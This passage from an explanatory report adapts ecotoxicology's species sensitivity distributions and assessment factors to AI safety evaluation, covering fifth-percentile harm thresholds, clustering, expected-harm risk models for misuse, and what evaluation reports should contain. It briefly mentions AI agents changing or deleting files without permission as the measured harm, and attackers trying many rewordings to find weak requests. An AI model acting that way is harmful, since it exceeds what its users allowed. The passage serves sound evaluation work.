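Clustering in use therefore makes a first extreme case less likely, and the forecast should use nθ in place of n. In the invented example, a million queries with θ = 1/25 count as 40,000, and the forecast for the highest probability falls from 26% to 9%. Clustering in the test weakens what an evaluator can claim. If 1,000 tested queries are 40 queries with 25 copies each and none exceeds the limit, the 95% upper bound on the share that would exceed it is 7.2%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent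 queries.

The harm probabilities of real rewordings can differ by several orders of magnitude, so θ for the 309 requests is probably well above 1/25. An evaluator also cannot calculate θ from the effective sample size, because that reflects correlation among all cases rather than only the extreme ones. Buriticá and colleagues describe a series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus random noise. If the noise is normally distributed, θ is 1 despite the strong correlation. If the noise follows a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a heavier tail, θ for the absolute values is 0.34, so extreme values come in clusters of about three.

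To estimate θ, an evaluator can count the requests with at least one rewording above a high limit and divide by the total number of rewordings above it. If 12 rewordings from four requests exceed the limit, the estimate is 1/3. An estimate based on only four such requests is very uncertain, and θ may differ at the more extreme limits that the forecast concerns.

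## How should such an estimate enter a safety decision?

A fifth-percentile threshold can help set a limit on how much people use an AI system, but whether to deploy it also depends on how often each task occurs and how serious the harm would be. Chemical regulators also adjust the HC5, usually dividing it by a safety margin, called an *assessment factor*, to allow for what the distribution leaves out.

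### From an HC5 to a legal limit

Guidance from ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, sets the factor for fresh water according to how much is known about the chemical.

| Available data | Starting value | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term tests on a fish, an invertebrate and an alga | Lowest half-effect concentration | 1,000 |
| One long-term test, on a fish or water flea | Long-term result | 100 |
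| Long-term tests at two levels of the food chain | Lowest result | 50 |
| Long-term tests at three levels of the food chain | Lowest result | 10 |
| Long-term tests on at least ten species from eight groups | HC5 | 1 to 5 |

An assessor who wants to divide the HC5 by less than 5 has to justify it. ECHA asks assessors to consider the quality of the data, the variety of species, what is known about how the chemical acts, the statistical uncertainty of the HC5, and any results from field studies or experimental ponds. They can judge the statistical uncertainty by comparing the best estimate of the HC5 with its 95% confidence limit.

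The European Commission's *Technical Guidance For Deriving Environmental Quality Standards* (2018) uses the same range of 1 to 5 and explains that the factor covers "residual" uncertainty. The HC5 already allows for differences in sensitivity between species, but not for the difference between a laboratory and a river, or for species that eat or compete with one another. Testing AI tasks separately leaves a similar gap, because it would miss harm that arises when one agent's output becomes another agent's input.

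European rules for pesticides use slightly different factors. Pickford (2013), in *Tier 2 Effects and Risk Assessment*, lists a factor of 3 for plants and for long-term effects, and 3 to 6 for short-term effects on invertebrates. For short-term effects on fish and other vertebrates, the factor is 3 if the HC5 comes from concentrations that kill few or no animals, and 9 if it comes from concentrations that kill half of them. An AI evaluator who used a 50% chance of harm can convert it to a stricter level with the formula for independent runs, and so does not need an extra factor for this.

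Pickford gives several reasons for choosing a factor above 3 for invertebrates, such as a lower confidence limit below a third of the HC5, or a steep distribution. When the distribution is steep, exceeding the limit affects many species at once. For AI tasks with the example's standard deviation of 0.735, exposure at three times the fifth-percentile threshold would affect 16% of tasks. If the standard deviation were 0.2, it would affect 77%.

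### Are the factors arbitrary?

Spurgeon, Lahive and colleagues (2020), in *Species Sensitivity to Toxic Substances*, call the size of the factors "largely arbitrary". They say limits based on these factors are sometimes too cautious and sometimes fail to protect vulnerable species, especially when a chemical has an effect that standard tests do not measure. One of their examples is diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory drug that harmed vulture populations.

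In *Assessment factors in species sensitivity distributions for the derivation of guideline values* (2022), Fox and Batley object in particular to dividing an HC5 by a factor. Ecotoxicologists developed SSDs partly because critics considered assessment factors too subjective, and adding a factor to an SSD brings back that subjectivity. Fox and Batley recommend using enough data and averaging several fitted curves instead. But averaging did not reduce the large errors in Iwasaki and Yanagihara's test on 35 chemicals, and no method of fitting laboratory data can show how conditions in a river differ from those in a laboratory.

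Belanger and Carr (2019), in *SSDs revisited*, agree that the factor is partly a policy decision, but argue that evidence can guide it. For 22 data sets, they calculated how low an additional toxicity value would have to be to divide the HC5 by 2, 3, 5 or 10, and how likely such a value was. They concluded that factors of 1 to 5 are reasonable for well-studied chemicals with good data. Both worked for Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods manufacturer with an interest in small factors.

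This test can understate the uncertainty in the estimate, as the ten tasks show. An eleventh task would halve the estimate of 15.5 runs if its threshold were 7.6 runs, and divide it by five if its threshold were 0.8 runs. The chances of drawing a threshold that low or lower are about 4% and 0.5%, respectively. A factor of 5 would therefore cover the effect of almost any single new task, but it would not cover the 95% tolerance bound of 1.8 runs, which is more than eight times lower than the estimate. The test adds only one task, but all ten original tasks could be unrepresentative together. With 100 tasks and the same spread, the bound would be only 1.6 times lower than the estimate, so a factor of 5 would leave room for other errors.

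Tests in experimental ponds, which contain whole communities of species, also support the factors. A 2014 comparison for 21 insecticides found that the HC5 divided by 3 was below the concentration that harmed the ponds' communities in 23 of 27 cases, and the HC5 divided by 6 was below it in 25.

A factor that works for known chemicals can fail for new ones. Brock and Van Wijngaarden (2012) compared pond results for 31 insecticides with a simpler limit, the concentration that affects half of the water fleas tested, divided by 100. This limit was protective for two older classes of insecticide and most insecticides in a third, but not for neonicotinoids or most of the insecticides that disrupt insect growth.

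AI evaluators have no established equivalent of the pond experiments. They could build one by recording harm in monitored deployments and comparing it with the thresholds estimated beforehand. Until then, an AI assessment factor of 5 would be a guess. A factor calibrated on chatbots might also fail for agents that can move money or delete files.

### What the fifth percentile ignores

The fifth percentile does not show how severe the harm is on the worst 5% of tasks or how often people perform them. The Government of Canada's *Use of assessment factors in ecological risk assessment* states the general assumption behind limits on chemicals, that protecting the most sensitive species will protect the ecosystem. A limit set at the HC5 leaves the most sensitive 5% of species unprotected, and Spurgeon and colleagues warn that these may include species on which the ecosystem depends. The 5% of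 tasks with the lowest thresholds could likewise include important tasks, such as prescribing drugs in a hospital.

In this invented example, a firm has 100 tasks and can choose among three AI systems. Five tasks involve tidying meeting notes, with ten runs each per month and a cost of $50 for each harmful outcome. Another five involve payments, with 1,000 runs each and a cost of $5,000. The other 90 have 100 runs each and a cost of $200.

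All three systems have a fifth-percentile threshold of 20 runs, which corresponds to a harm rate of 3.4%. System A causes harm at this rate on the five note-taking tasks, and system B does so on the five payment tasks. System C causes harm at this rate on one note-taking task and in half of the runs on the other four. The harm rate on all remaining tasks is 0.01%.

| Measure | System A | System B | System C |
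|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth-percentile threshold, runs | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average harm rate on the worst five tasks | 3.4% | 3.4% | 41% |
| Expected harmful outcomes per month | 3.1 | 171 | 22 |
| Expected cost per month | $2,800 | $852,000 | $3,700 |

System B's harms cost about 300 times as much as system A's, but neither the percentile nor the tail average of harm rates distinguishes the two systems. The tail average does show that system C is much worse than system A on its worst tasks, which the percentile misses. The firm could make the tail average reflect severity and use by averaging monthly costs instead of harm rates. The five most expensive tasks then average $500 a month for systems A and C, and about $170,000 for system B.

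A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $1,000. A hospital or regulator that wants to avoid disasters would therefore also need a limit on the chance of very large losses.

Having few tasks also makes expected harm hard to estimate. On the log-normal curve corrected for measurement error, the 5% of tasks with the lowest thresholds account for about 41% of all harmful outcomes if people perform every task equally often. An evaluator who happens to miss those tasks will underestimate expected harm and overestimate the percentile.

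### Thresholds based on expected harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes expected harm as the common measure for deliberate misuse. Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model requires stronger protection, but define them differently. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks is based on additional expected harm, while OpenAI's are based on what the model can do. A model can therefore cross one company's threshold without crossing another's, even if both thresholds describe similar attacks.

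For each route to harm, the expected annual harm is

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

The evaluator calculates the expected harm from each route with and without AI, then adds up the differences. Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud 10,000 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $100,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If an AI system increases the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 2%, the expected harm rises to $24 million, so the system adds $14 million.

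Anterola and colleagues then multiply the harm due to AI by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 if the model is available to the public through the developer's servers, and lower if only approved users have access. It can be above 1 if anyone can download the model, because users can then remove its safeguards. Halving this number would reduce the $14 million to $7 million without changing any task's harm threshold.

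Expected harm is easier to compare with the law. California and New York define catastrophic risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The comparison is inexact because California's law concerns a single incident, while the model gives an annual total.

The inputs are very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use $500 billion as the annual cost of cybercrime without AI, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An AI system that increased this cost by 1% would add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year across that interval. They describe their attack volumes, success rates and release multipliers as their own illustrative assumptions, which do not determine release decisions. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a numerical threshold. For AI systems that automate AI research, they instead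 measure whether a model breaks the existing trend in AI progress.

Their model for misuse builds on a method published by Murray and colleagues in 2025. It has six steps:

1. Describe specific scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking small firms with ransomware.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities without AI.
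4. Choose measurable indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation to produce a distribution of annual harm.

Researchers have used the method to build nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. For one of them, nine security experts made estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. The whole process took eight weeks and cost $10,000. The estimated damage depended much more on BountyBench, a test that uses real software vulnerabilities, than on Cybench, a set of security exercises. The researchers have not yet checked the results against real incidents, and they assume the quantities are independent. One critic suggested that it would be more accurate to show the experts an AI model's capabilities and ask them directly for the total damage.

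### Where a percentile fits in a risk model

A fifth-percentile threshold could be an indicator in the fourth step. Experts would then estimate, for example, how an attack's success rate would change if the threshold fell from 100 runs to 10. Such estimates do not yet exist and would have to be specific to a set of tasks.

The distribution behind the percentile is more directly useful, because it gives an average harm rate to use as the chance of success. For the ten tasks, the corrected log-normal curve gives an average of about 0.75% per run, close to the 0.83% calculated directly from the table. This average suits accidents in ordinary work, where the firm's needs determine which tasks people perform, provided that the evaluator weights each task by how often it is performed.

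For deliberate misuse, the low tail matters more than the average because attackers can choose how to ask. If an attacker has 20 independent ways to ask for the same harmful help, there is a 64% chance that at least one is among the 5% of requests with the lowest thresholds. An average over all requests would underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

The percentile cannot replace the number of attempts, the harm per success or the effect of the release conditions. It also does not include a baseline, so the evaluator would need to measure how often people cause the same harm when they do the tasks without AI.

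Combining percentiles from several stages of an attack is also a mistake. Suppose an attack has three stages, and the evaluator multiplies the 95th percentiles of their success rates. If the rates are independent and log-normal with the same spread, the product of the true rates exceeds this figure in only about 0.2% of cases, not 5%. The risk model needs the full distribution for each stage and any correlation between stages.

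### Acting on the estimate or on the bound

For the ten tasks, a firm would allow 15 runs per task if it set the limit at the point estimate, or one if it used the 95% tolerance bound. The table shows three limits, none corrected for measurement error. Its third column gives the share of tasks that would have reached their thresholds at each limit, averaged over many samples of ten tasks.

| Limit | Runs | Average share of tasks affected | Relative cost of setting the limit too high |
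|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 15.5 | 7.6% | Slightly less than 1 |
| Bound with 75% confidence | 7.1 | 3.8% | 3 |
| Bound with 95% confidence | 1.8 | 1.1% | 19 |

The last column shows when each limit is the best choice. It assumes that the loss from a mistake is proportional to the mistake's size on the logarithmic scale. If setting the limit too high is r times as bad as setting it too low by the same factor, the best confidence level is r/(1 + r). A 95% bound therefore makes sense if too high a limit is 19 times as bad. That ratio may be reasonable for drug prescriptions, but it is hard to justify for meeting notes.

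Suppose the firm wants to allow ten runs per task. If the true fifth percentile is 5 runs, a firm that acted on the point estimate would let about 11% of tasks reach their thresholds, causing additional harm. If the true fifth percentile is 24 runs, only about 1.5% of tasks would reach their thresholds within ten runs, and a firm that followed the bound would lose most of the system's benefits for little gain in safety.

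A rule based on the point estimate also gives developers of unsafe systems an incentive to test few tasks. Suppose a regulator requires a fifth-percentile threshold of at least 16 runs, and a system's true value is 8. With the example's spread, the system would pass about 23% of the time if its developer tested ten tasks, but less than 1% of the time with 100. Under a rule based on the 95% bound, it would pass less than 5% of the time with any number of tasks, and the developer of a safer system would have a reason to test more tasks.

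A firm could temporarily allow only a few runs per task and have people check every output while the evaluator tests more tasks. Testing more tasks usually raises the bound, and the firm could then allow more runs. The *Technical Guidance For Deriving Environmental Quality Standards* makes the scientist responsible for explaining the uncertainties and ways to reduce them. Policymakers can then treat a standard as advice if they decide it is too uncertain for legal use.

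### What a report should contain

A fifth-percentile threshold is hard to check unless the report explains how the evaluator obtained it. The table lists the main items to report, with possible entries for the ten-task example.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Task population | All requests from a firm's staff in March; ten drawn at random with equal chances |
| Exposure scale | Complete runs, with the software restarted each time |
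| Harm level | 50% chance of at least one file changed or deleted without permission |
| Runs per task | Runs and harmful outcomes for every task, such as one harmful outcome in 23 runs for task 1 |
| Treatment of intervals | Standard error of 0.4 for each log threshold; no results known only as lower limits |
| Grouping | No known groups; no correction for correlation |
| Distribution | Log-normal, with a log-logistic curve as a check |
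| Point estimate | 15.5 runs, or 24 after correcting for measurement error |
| Tolerance bound | 1.8 runs with 95% confidence, before the correction |

The report should also identify the version of the AI system, its settings and tools, and the grader's error rates. If the evaluator or regulator applies an assessment factor, the report should give the estimate before and after dividing by it and explain the reasons for the factor, so that readers can distinguish the measurement from the judgement.

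Publishing the counts for each task is especially useful because other researchers can then repeat the calculation with different assumptions. For the ten tasks, they would find that a limit of ten runs per task is below the estimated fifth percentile on some common curves and above it on others.
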